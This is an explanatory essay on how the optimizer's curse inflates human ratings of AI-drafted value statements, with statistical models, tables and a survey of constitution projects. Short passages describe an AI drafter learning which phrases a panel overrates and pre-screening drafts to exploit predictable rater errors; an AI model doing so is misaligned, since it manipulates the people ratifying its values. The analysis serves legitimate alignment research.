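# Why the highest-rated AI-drafted value statement is overrated: the optimizer's curse in human ratification

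## Choosing among AI-drafted value statements by human rating

The optimizer's curse is that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, as long as they contain some error.

The optimizer's curse applies to propose-and-ratify designs in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. In these designs, an AI system drafts many candidate statements of human values, people rate the drafts, and the system must follow the one rated highest. Because the ratings contain error, the winner tends to be a draft whose rating was too high, and people end up with a statement they endorse less than its score suggests.

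Such a design assumes that a written statement can steer an AI system. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced one way of doing this, called Constitutional AI. Developers write principles in plain language, and a language model learns to criticise and revise its own answers against them. People in the field now call any such document a constitution.

### Why an AI would draft and people would decide

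Developers can write the principles themselves. According to *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), most work on AI constitutions so far has treated the text as something developers write once. The obvious objection is that a few employees cannot speak for everyone the system will serve, but asking more people gives someone much more to read. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) points out that millions of people might contribute, each with many views that overlap or conflict, and somebody has to condense these into a list short enough to use.

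OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares human and machine drafting on a small scale. The company collected judgements from about 1,000 people and tried two ways of turning them into changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A researcher who read the material as a whole recognised the importance of indirect suicidal intent in one conversation, which the automated method missed. But only the automated method can handle much larger numbers of people, which is most of the case for AI drafting, even though individual AI drafts may be worse than human ones.

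At the other extreme, a machine could work out human values and act on them with no human check. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004, in which a system computes what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But a system can infer the wrong thing from good data, and nobody would notice. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers both politely ask what that means. The annotator preferred the second answer. Someone who saw only that choice might conclude that people like more detail, since the second answer was more detailed. But the annotator wrote that the first answer seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". A machine that inferred a principle from the choice alone could have made the same mistake, and a person reading that principle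 would have had a chance to object.

OpenAI concedes that an update process with many automated parts may also lack sufficient legitimacy, because people find such parts hard to interpret. A written text at least gives people something to read, cite and argue with, which is why Beltoft and colleagues favor governing the document rather than the training method.

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) doubt that a vote on AI-written text should settle anything. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure people use to find it. They would use AI-written summaries of public opinion to guide further debate, and they warn against making those summaries binding.

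### How close real projects come

In a full propose-and-ratify design, an AI writes several candidate value statements, people rate them, and the top-rated one takes effect. The projects of 2025 and 2026 each use part of this design.

OpenAI's exercise is probably the closest example of this. Participants in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. In the automated version of the method, another model looked for disagreements between the two sets of rankings, proposed edits to the Spec, and kept the edits that improved the fit with the participants. Selecting AI-drafted edits by their fit with human rankings leaves room for an optimizer's curse, since some may have survived because they fitted the quirks of these particular people and prompts. But the participants never rated the edits themselves.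 OpenAI says that it did not validate the final proposals with them, and it decided by internal review which to adopt, postpone or drop.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, provide a scale for judging such arrangements. At level 0 an organisation decides alone. At level 1 the public's output informs the organisation, at level 2 that output takes effect unless the organisation uses a veto with preset rules, and at level 3 the output is binding. Levels 4 and 5 concern who may start such processes and who controls their rules. Ratification in any strong sense begins at level 2, and OpenAI's exercise is at level 1. An earlier precedent, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), seems to be at level 1 too. In it, members of the public voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on rules that other participants had written.

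In a second OpenAI project, people came closer to rating the statements directly. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) showed participants six ready-made criteria for a good answer to each prompt. Participants rated each criterion from -10 to 10 and could add their own. Language models, with human review, then reworded the criteria, merged duplicates, and kept up to four from a pool of about 15 per prompt, choosing those with the highest average ratings that did not conflict. This is a real case of keeping the top-rated few, and the curse should be worse here because each added criterion was rated only by the participant who wrote it. One person's rating carries much more error than an average over many people, yet a single enthusiastic 10 could compete with such an average unless merging diluted it. Still, the result was a research dataset of criteria for individual prompts, and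 nobody adopted it as a constitution.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, describes a charter of 11 articles and a survey of 163 Swiss residents about it. Excluding neutral responses, average agreement was 97.3 percent, and the least popular article received 92.6 percent. The developers then had another language model score answers on controversial topics by how well they followed the charter, and used those scores in training. Politeness or agreeable wording may have inflated the 97.3 percent, but the optimizer's curse did not arise at that step because the residents judged only one charter and the survey was not used to choose it from several.

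Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected citizens choose three constitutions from a pool. Companies would have to train models on one of the three to win US federal contracts. AI labs, research organisations and petitioners with 100,000 signatures would supply the pool, and the texts may have human authors.

Drafting value statements is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Can AI agents make law* (2026), AI agents produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses, and the themes differed by model, which suggests that drafts from different systems would differ in substance as well as wording. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 185 collected rules as uniform principles and needed to correct only about one in nine. They then used a statistical method to select 15 of 58 principles for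 a safety constitution, with no panel to approve the result. People's judgements were included in experiments with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements, and in Bell and colleagues' comparison of two finished constitutions. But no published study seems to have measured how far the winning rating of an adopted value statement exceeded people's actual opinion of it.

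### Sixteen drafts and nine raters

Suppose an AI writes 16 drafts of a short statement on when an assistant should respect a person's wishes and when it should protect that person from harm. Nine people read all 16 drafts and score each from 1 (reject) to 7 (fully endorse). A draft's rating is the mean of its nine scores, and the draft with the highest rating takes effect. Draft 11 wins with a rating of 5.9.

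The nine people stand in for a larger public. Take the thing of interest to be the average score that the whole population would give a draft if everyone read it. This is the draft's target value. (One could instead choose its endorsement after long reflection, and the choice between such targets is a hard question in its own right, but the definitions work the same way.) The rating error is the difference between the rating and the target value. If the population would give draft 11 a 5.4, its rating error is 0.5. If draft 4 has a rating of 5.1 and a target value of 5.3, its rating error is -0.2. In symbols, for draft $i$ with rating $R_i$, target value $V_i$ and rating error $e_i$:

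$$R_i = V_i + e_i$$

The errors arise because a different nine people would have given different scores, and the same nine might have read a phrase more favorably at another time of day. A generous rater who adds a point to every draft doesn't affect the choice, because all 16 scores rise equally. Only errors that differ from draft to draft can change the winner.

Assume the panel is unbiased, so that each draft's error $e_i$ would average zero over many fresh panels. Overrating, the expected value of $R_w - V_w$ where $w$ is the winning draft, is still above zero. For example, suppose two drafts both have a target value of 5.0, and the panel rates each half a point too high or half a point too low, independently and with equal chance. The higher rating is 4.5 only when both ratings are too low, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 5.5. The winner's rating therefore averages 5.25,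 so the overrating is a quarter of a point. Because overrating is an average over many such choices, a particular winner may be underrated, as happens here when both ratings are too low.

### Where the idea comes from

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers, explained in 1971 that the company that wins an auction for drilling rights tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil in the ground. This became known as the winner's curse. Harrison and March argued in 1984 that an organisation choosing among its own alternatives should expect post-decision disappointment even without rival bidders. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general effect, showed that it arises from unbiased estimates, and proposed Bayesian methods for adjusting the estimates beforehand. Their version fits ratification best because the running example has one panel estimating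 the value of many drafts, rather than many bidders estimating the value of one tract of land.

AI safety researchers usually encounter the same effect as Goodhart's law. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind such failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them in more detail.

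In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. This is the same effect as the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as the most fundamental of the four and as unavoidable with any inexact measure. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Among 16 ordinary drafts, the ones with an agreeable style may well be better, but the best-liked of a million drafts might be so vague that every reader finds their own opinions in it.

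Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises a measure without improving what it is meant to measure. If the organisers notice that drafts with a warm opening paragraph do well, and add one to every draft, the ratings will rise while the values in the drafts stay the same. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. A drafter aiming to get a particular clause adopted could learn which phrases a panel tends to overrate and surround the clause with them.

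### The honest drafter

Much of the unease about letting an AI write down the values it will follow concerns the adversarial kind, so it helps to assume it away and see what is left. Suppose that the drafter has no aim except to state human values well, and that it does not know which of its drafts the panel will overrate. On Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, an adversarial effect needs an agent whose goals differ from those of the people choosing, and here there is none. The regressional effect needs only noisy ratings and a choice of the highest. The drafter's honesty changes neither of these. Draft 11's extra half point arose among nine readers after the drafter had finished its work. (Extremal and causal effects could survive as well, if the search is long enough or the organisers tinker with the drafts.)

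The drafter's ignorance of which drafts the panel will overrate matters as much as its honesty, because an honest drafter that could foresee these errors could warn the panel. Ignorance is also a stronger assumption than it may sound. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which rewards whatever raters liked, including what they liked by mistake. A model could therefore learn to write in ways that people overrate, without intending to mislead anyone. The panel would then tend to overrate its drafts even before choosing among them, and picking the top-rated one would add the optimizer's curse to that error. An honest and ignorant drafter is therefore a favourable case for the design, and real drafters may well fall short of it.

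## The statistics of picking the highest-rated draft

### Why the winner's error averages above zero

With two equal drafts, the overrating was a quarter of a point, but the effect doesn't depend on those numbers. Smith and Winkler proved it for any number of options with unbiased estimates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out both steps of the proof in full.

Let $b$ be the draft with the highest target value and $w$ the draft with the highest rating. Because $w$ won, $R_w \ge R_b$. Because $b$ is truly the best, $V_w \le V_b$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

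$$R_w - V_w \ge R_b - V_b$$

so the winner's error is at least as large as the error of the truly best draft. Suppose draft 7 is the best of the 16, with a target value of 5.5 and a rating of 5.6. Draft 11, with a target value of 5.4, can beat it only with a rating above 5.6, which takes an error of more than 0.2.

The second step is to average over many panels. The panel's errors don't affect which draft is truly best, so that draft's error averages zero. The winner's error is never smaller than the best draft's error, so it averages at least zero. The average is above zero if another draft sometimes wins, because a worse draft can outscore the best one only if its error is larger. The errors don't need to follow a particular distribution or be independent across drafts.

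### How far apart the drafts are

The proof does not show how large the effect is. Smith and Winkler illustrated its size with three options whose true values are all zero, using independent estimates from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect a disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. If a panel's rating error has a standard deviation of half a point, the winner of three equally good drafts is overrated by about 0.42 points on average.

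The decision maker in this example can't choose badly, since all three options are worth the same. Overrating a draft is therefore different from picking the wrong one, and it is greatest when the drafts are equally good.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about the theorem, objected that equal true values are a corner case, and that the curse matters less the more the true values vary. This is correct, but the curse fades more slowly than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and the disappointments they published were too small. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they traced the error to their simulation and thanked Tim Nieman for pointing it out.

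| Gap between neighbouring true values (in standard deviations of the estimates) | Published disappointment | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The wrong figures are still in circulation. Ben-Haim's notes, dated December 2019, reproduce them.

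When the options are one standard deviation of estimation error apart, the decision maker picks the best one almost three times in four, but should still expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by more than half a standard deviation. Even the best option tends to win when its estimate is too high. If a panel's ratings had half-point errors and three drafts were spaced half a point apart, the winner would still be overrated by about 0.27 points on average.

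### The normal model

Real drafts wouldn't be evenly spaced, and nobody knows their target values in advance, so a more useful model treats those values as random too. Suppose the target values of the AI's drafts are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $t$, and the panel's rating of each draft adds an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) works out this model for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best test score. The algebra is the same for people choosing among drafts.

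Variances of independent quantities add, so the ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$. Write $m(n)$ for the average value of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (The disappointments of 0.56, 0.85 and 1.03 above are $m(2)$, $m(3)$ and $m(4)$.) The winner's rating then exceeds the average draft's by

$$E[R_w] - \mu = m(n)\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$$

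How much of this is real depends on the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance that comes from real differences between drafts:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}$$

A draft can get a high rating by being good or by being lucky. If the drafts differ a lot and the errors are small, a high rating mostly reflects quality, and if the drafts are much alike, it mostly reflects luck. With normal distributions the split is exactly proportional. A draft rated one point above average has a target value that is, on average, above average by one point times the reliability. The panel picks the winner by looking only at ratings, so the same proportion applies to it:

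$$E[V_w] - \mu = m(n)\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{overrating} = m(n)\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

Hu and Tang point out that this is the breeder's equation from genetics. If a farmer breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yield, the next generation keeps only the heritable part of their advantage. Reliability here corresponds to heritability.

Under this model the panel is right to adopt the draft with the highest rating, because that draft also has the highest expected target value. Its mistake would be to believe the rating. (If the errors are much larger for some drafts than for others, or occasionally enormous, the choice itself can get worse.)

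Hu and Tang also checked the normal model against data. Small language models wrote new versions of an instruction, four at a time. The researchers picked the best of each four on one set of test questions, then scored it on other questions. When they used only 16 questions for selection, the winner kept between 1 and 51 percent of its advantage on the other questions, depending on the task and language model. The normal model predicted that percentage with an average error of about 6 percentage points. It overestimated reliability where a few rewrites were disastrously bad, because those inflated the apparent differences between versions. The results support the arithmetic, but they are little help in estimating $t$ and $s$ for value statements, because they come from test scores for instructions rather than human ratings of values.

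### From two drafts to a thousand

For the example of 16 drafts and nine raters, suppose target values have a mean of 4 on the 7-point scale and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a single rater's error on a draft has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Averaging over nine independent raters divides the error's standard deviation by the square root of nine, so $s = 0.5$ and the reliability is one half. These inputs are invented, so the results below illustrate the formulas rather than estimate what a real panel would do.

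| Drafts ($n$) | $m(n)$ | Winner's average rating | Winner's average target value | Overrating | Average target value of the truly best draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.40 | 4.20 | 0.20 | 4.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.25 | 4.62 | 0.62 | 4.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.77 | 4.89 | 0.89 | 5.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.29 | 5.15 | 1.15 | 5.62 |

With 16 drafts, people see a rating of about 5.25 on a statement that the population would rate about 4.62. (Draft 11's rating of 5.9 is a lucky one on these assumptions. The top rating among 16 drafts gets that high only about once in 18 panels.)

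The winner's true value rises with every row as well. Since reliability is one half, each extra tenth of a point in the winner's rating is half improvement and half error, whether there are two drafts or a thousand. So in this model a longer search still produces a better statement, but the rating overstates its quality by more. The winner's true value also falls further behind that of the best draft, from 0.08 points with two drafts to 0.47 with a thousand. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a guide to this kind of calculation, notes that as the number of candidates grows, the top candidate on one measure is less likely to be the top candidate on a second, imperfectly correlated measure.

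The growth in $m(n)$ is slow. The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds some large value $x$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$. Among $n$ draws, the largest tends to lie near the value that about one draw in $n$ exceeds. Setting $e^{-x^2/2} = 1/n$ gives

$$x = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

This formula describes the pace of growth well but estimates the actual value poorly. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compare it with exact results. For 50 draws it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25, and for 10,000 draws 4.29 instead of 3.85. They recommend dropping it unless $n$ is "fantastically large". For other values of $n$, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a formula that can be evaluated on a pocket calculator, $m(n) \approx (0.2069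 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$. It agrees with every value in the table to within 0.01.

Going from 16 drafts to 1,000 gives the panel over sixty times as much reading but less than doubles the overrating. With enough drafts, the model also predicts impossible ratings. For a million drafts, $m(n)$ is 4.86, which would put the winner's average rating at 7.4 on a scale that ends at 7.

The square-root expression is still useful as a ceiling because it doesn't assume that target values are normal. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The winner's error can't be greater than the largest error among all the candidates, and that largest error averages at most $s\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ if errors are normal or have extremes no more common than normal errors do. Tian, Hu and colleagues were using noisy test scores to choose among edits to the software around an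 AI agent. One test run per edit had a standard deviation of 0.023, so with 10 to 30 edits, selection alone could inflate the winner's score by up to 0.05 or 0.06 on average, more than their 0.035 threshold for a real difference. Averaging four runs per edit halved the noise and lowered the ceiling to between 0.025 and 0.030. In the example with 16 drafts and half-point errors, the ceiling is 1.18 points, well above the model's 0.62.

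Slow growth can still matter a lot if the rules set a minimum rating for ratification. Suppose a draft needs at least a 5, and every draft the AI writes has a target value of exactly 4. A panel that reads one draft will pass it by luck about 2 percent of the time. If the panel reads 16 such drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 31 percent. With 100 drafts the chance is 90 percent, so the minimum rating gives almost no protection.

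### More raters or more drafts

A larger panel reduces overrating proportionally more than it reduces rating error. With 16 drafts, going from 9 raters to 36 halves the rating error but cuts the overrating by more than two thirds, from 0.62 to 0.20. With 100 raters, the overrating is 0.08. Smaller errors lower the top rating, and a larger share of it reflects real value. The winning draft's average target value also rises, from 4.62 with 9 raters to 4.79 with 36.

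But people's time is limited, and the same hours could go into reading more drafts. Suppose the organisers can afford 144 ratings in total, which is what nine people reading 16 drafts comes to. They could instead have 36 people read 4 drafts, or 3 people read 48. With $n$ drafts there are $144/n$ raters for each, so

$$s^2 = 1.5^2 \times \frac{n}{144}$$

and the formulas above give the following results. The true gain is the amount by which the winner's target value exceeds the average draft's.

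| Drafts | Raters per draft | Reliability | True gain | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 48 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.67 |

On a fixed budget, searching through more drafts eventually makes the result worse. The adopted statement is worth less with 48 drafts than with 16, even though its rating is about one point higher (6.23 against 5.25), so comparing the winning ratings would rank the two exercises in the wrong order.

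The true gain hardly changes between 12 and 24 drafts, while the overrating doubles. If the inputs are roughly right, organisers who can't tell where the best number lies should lean towards fewer drafts, since they would lose almost no quality and get a much less inflated rating. The best number is higher if drafts differ more than assumed here, or if individual raters are more consistent.

### Errors that drafts share and errors that raters share

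So far we have assumed that all errors are independent. In practice some will be shared, and their effect depends heavily on whether they are shared across drafts or across raters.

Errors that all drafts share, like the generous rater's extra point, cancel. If the two equal drafts from the earlier example are both rated half a point too high half the time and both half a point too low the other half, the winner is overrated by zero on average instead of a quarter of a point. Smith and Winkler used a similar example to show that positively correlated estimates weaken the curse. Negative correlation strengthens it, because if one draft is rated half a point too high whenever the other is rated half a point too low, the winner is always overrated by half a point.

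Shared error of this kind can be a large part of the total. In Hu and Tang's experiments, it made up 40 to 56 percent of the error variance in the candidates' measured gains, because they compared all candidates with the same existing instruction on the same questions. Only the remaining error could affect which candidate won. A panel that is generous to every draft will still overrate the winner, but this is ordinary bias and would be just as large with only one draft.

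Differences in raters' generosity cancel out only if the same people read every draft. If the organisers give each draft to a different group of nine, some groups will by chance be more generous and give their draft a higher rating. If raters' general generosity has a standard deviation of one point, using separate groups raises the overrating for 16 drafts from 0.62 to 0.82. Separate groups are likely whenever there are hundreds of drafts, because nobody can read them all.

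Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters of a draft share. If Draft 11 contains a phrase that sounds reassuring, and all nine people on the panel give it an extra point for that, their average is a full point too high. Adding more people who react the same way won't lower it. The error also doesn't cancel when drafts are compared, because the other drafts don't contain the phrase, so it helps determine which draft wins.

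Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of raters. If the errors of any two raters on the same draft have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ raters carry as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However large $k$ gets, this never exceeds $1/\rho$. Suppose $\rho$ is only 0.1. Nine raters then count as five, and the overrating for 16 drafts is 0.95 instead of 0.62. A hundred raters count as about nine, which brings the overrating back to 0.62, and an unlimited number would leave it at 0.58. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed such limits for sources of information in general and found that they "tend to be remarkably low".

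Organisers short of human raters might add AI models as judges, but these models seem to share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. Human annotators' errors overlap too, and Kohli puts their effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset.

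AI judges give similar results on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models choosing the better of two answers were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations among 13 AI judges and found a ceiling of about 2.0 independent judges on two datasets and 1.4 on a third. None of these studies asked anyone to rate statements of values, so the correlations for that task could be higher or lower.

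Whether a shared reaction is an error depends on the target value. If the target is the whole population's average score, and the population would like the reassuring phrase as much as the panel did, the extra point is part of the target value. It is an error if the panel likes the phrase more than the population would, for example because all nine raters live in the same city. It is also an error if the target is what people would endorse after reflection and the phrase would no longer appeal to them by then.

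### Which drafts count

The number $n$ in these formulas is the number of drafts that competed, which can be much larger than the number published. Suppose a panel rates 100 drafts and the organisers publish the top five with their ratings. A reader who treats the winner as the best of five would expect it to be overrated by about 0.41 points, but it is the best of 100, so the expected overrating is 0.89 points. Leaving out the other 95 drafts doesn't undo the selection, because the winner made the list only by having a higher rating, error included, than they did.

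Drafts that the panel never saw are harder to account for. An AI might write 1,000 statements, screen them with its own scoring method, and show people the 16 that score highest. If its scoring errors are unrelated to the panel's errors, the discarded drafts don't add to the panel's overrating, and the screening just gives the panel a better set to choose from. But a scoring method based on human ratings would probably favour some of the same things that people overrate, and then the discarded drafts would add to the overrating too.

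In an extreme case, the AI's own selection can inflate the rating substantially even though the panel sees only one draft. Suppose the panel has the same half-point error as before, but half of the error's variance comes from reactions that the AI can predict exactly. The AI scores 1,000 drafts by their target value plus this predictable part of the error, and submits only the highest-scoring one. The panel's average rating is then about 5.98 for a statement worth 5.32, an overrating of 0.66 points. The panel made no selection, so someone who knew only that it had approved a single draft would see no reason to suspect an optimizer's curse.

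Near-duplicates, by contrast, reduce the overrating, because 16 drafts provide fewer than 16 separate chances at a high rating if many of them are almost the same. If the AI wrote four distinct statements and copied each four times, and raters gave all copies of a statement the same score, $n$ would effectively be 4. The winner's average rating would fall from 5.25 to 4.73 and the overrating from 0.62 to 0.36. This may well be relevant to AI drafts. Kohli cites Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that language models give strikingly similar outputs on open-ended tasks, even when the models come from different developers.

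Similar drafts don't always get similar errors, though. Suppose all 16 drafts are rewordings of a single statement and have the same target value. If people's errors carry over completely from one wording to the next, all 16 ratings are equal, and picking the highest causes no overrating. If the errors are independent, perhaps because raters are tired or distracted at different moments, this is Smith and Winkler's case of equal true values, and the overrating is 0.88 points. If half the error variance carries over, the overrating is 0.62 points, the same as for 16 drafts that really differ. But picking from 16 different drafts also gets the population a statement 0.62 points better than average, an improvement it can't get from rewordings.

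Near-duplicate drafts always add less than distinct ones to the search for a good statement, but they add less to the overrating only to the extent that people repeat their mistakes on them. An organiser usually won't know how much people do this, so it is safest to count every draft. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, notes that the ceiling of $s\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ holds for normal errors even when they are not independent, so the full count gives a valid upper limit on the overrating however similar the drafts are.

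## When selection makes the choice itself worse

In the normal model, the top-rated draft is still the panel's best choice, even though its rating is too high. Some people in AI alignment conclude that the curse hardly matters, because those who end up disappointed could not have expected a better result from any other draft.

One way to make this argument is to imagine a panel whose members say which of two drafts they prefer but never score them. They don't predict how good the winner will be, so it can't fall short of their prediction. But if they make the same errors as a panel that gives scores, they adopt the same draft. On this view, the curse affects the winner's score but not which draft wins.

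This is correct for the normal model and somewhat more generally. If the errors are normal, have the same spread for every draft and are unrelated to the draft's quality, a higher rating means a higher expected target value, whatever the distribution of target values. When those conditions don't hold, the highest-rated draft can be a bad choice, and searching through more drafts can make the choice worse.

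### Drafts with unequal errors

A standard example in AI alignment has some options worth 10 and others worth -20. All the estimates are unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2 for the good options and 100 for the bad ones. With one option of each kind, the bad one gets the higher estimate about 38 percent of the time. With five of each, a bad option gets the highest estimate about 90 percent of the time, because there are five chances for a large overestimate.

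The average value of the chosen option falls from about -1.5 with two options to about -17 with ten. Picking at random would give -5 in both cases, so choosing by the estimates is better than picking at random when there are two options and worse when there are ten.

Ratings of value statements can't be this extreme, but milder numbers lead to the same reversal. Suppose eight of the 16 drafts are clear and have a target value of 4.5, while the other eight divide people and have a target value of 4.0. The panel's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for a clear draft and 0.8 for a divisive one. If the panel saw one draft of each kind, the divisive one would win 28 percent of the time, and the winner's target value would average 4.36. With all 16 drafts, a divisive one would win about 64 percent of the time, and the winner's target value would average about 4.18, which is lower than the 4.25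 expected from picking a draft at random.

Errors are also unequal when new drafts compete with an existing statement. Suppose people know from years of living with the current text that its target value is 5.0. The panel rates 16 new drafts, under the earlier assumptions (an average target value of 4 and a reliability of one half), and replaces the current text if any draft's rating exceeds 5. This happens about 73 percent of the time, and the replacement's target value averages only about 4.7. A new draft would need a rating above 6 for its expected target value to exceed 5.0. The panel that can only compare would make the same mistake without giving any scores.

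Nobody seems to have measured which kinds of value statement get the most variable ratings, but vague, novel or far-reaching drafts may be among them. If a draft tells an assistant to act wisely, each reader has to imagine what that involves, and they may imagine different things. People have no experience to draw on when they judge a novel draft, and they may be unable to picture the consequences of a far-reaching one, such as a draft that covers what an AI should do when a government collapses. If novelty does increase rating error, a longer search would be riskier than the normal model suggests, because it would probably turn up more unusual drafts.

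But vague language may also get high scores with little variation, as the Swiss charter's 97.3 percent agreement suggests. Raters who agree may still share an error, as with the reassuring phrase in draft 11.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as $x$ grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, since crashes are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

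An example with two drafts, one worth one point more than the other, shows why tails matter. For now, it ignores the scale's upper limit of 7. To get a rating 10 points above the worse draft's value, the worse draft needs an error of 10 and the better draft an error of 9. The table shows how many times as likely the better draft is as the worse one to reach a given rating. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the chance of a power-law error above $x$ falls as $x^{-2.5}$.

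| Rating needed, in points above the worse draft's value | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, a higher rating is stronger evidence that a draft is good. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger as ratings rise. With power-law errors, it gets weaker, until an extremely high rating is mainly evidence of an extremely large error.

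Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens in the limit. Let $V$ be a draft's target value and $X$ its error, independent of each other, and pick a draft at random from those with a rating of at least $r$. If the errors have a heavy tail, and a sufficiently heavier one than the target values have, then

$$\lim_{r\to\infty} E[V \mid V+X \ge r] = E[V]$$

so the selected draft is worth no more on average than one picked without looking at the ratings. If the errors have a light enough tail instead, and there is no limit to how good a draft can be, the expected value of the selected draft grows without limit.

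The proof of the first result sorts the passing drafts by target value. Most drafts have ordinary values, and they pass at about the same rate because a one-point difference in value barely changes the chance of a huge error. Extremely good drafts could pass on merit, but they are much rarer than huge errors. Few drafts pass by combining a fairly good value with a fairly large error, because with heavy tails a single enormous error is more likely than two moderately unlikely events together. Extremely bad drafts are rare and need an even larger error to pass. The passing drafts are therefore mostly ordinary ones with huge errors in their favor.

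The theorem is about a random draft rated above a threshold, but it also applies to the top-rated draft. Given the runner-up's rating, the winner is a random draft rated above it, so that rating acts as the threshold. As the number of drafts grows, the threshold rises, and the winner's expected value falls back towards the average.

The same theory also describes what happens before that limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, considered a large set of proposals whose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the errors were exponential, stricter selection improved the expected score at first, then made no further difference. They call this a weak Goodhart's law. When the errors followed a power law, the expected score rose, then dropped sharply and ended up at 0.5, the average across all proposals. They call this a strong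 Goodhart's law because stricter selection does harm. In their illustration, the errors' standard deviation was only 1/256 that of the true scores, so the ratings would have looked almost perfect on an ordinary sample.

The score drops because the errors follow a power law. The larger the error a proposal needs in order to pass, the further its rating tends to exceed the threshold when it does pass. A bad proposal needs a larger error than a good one, so among the proposals that pass, the bad ones tend to have higher ratings.

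The outcome also depends on the tail of the true scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if the true scores have a heavier tail than the errors, a high rating becomes an excellent guide, because the most extreme ratings belong to extremely good proposals. When both tails were heavy but the errors had the heavier one, selection sometimes did harm only when it was very strict. In one of their examples, the harm began only when selection reached about one proposal in four million, which is far stricter than a panel choosing one draft from 16, or even from 1,000.

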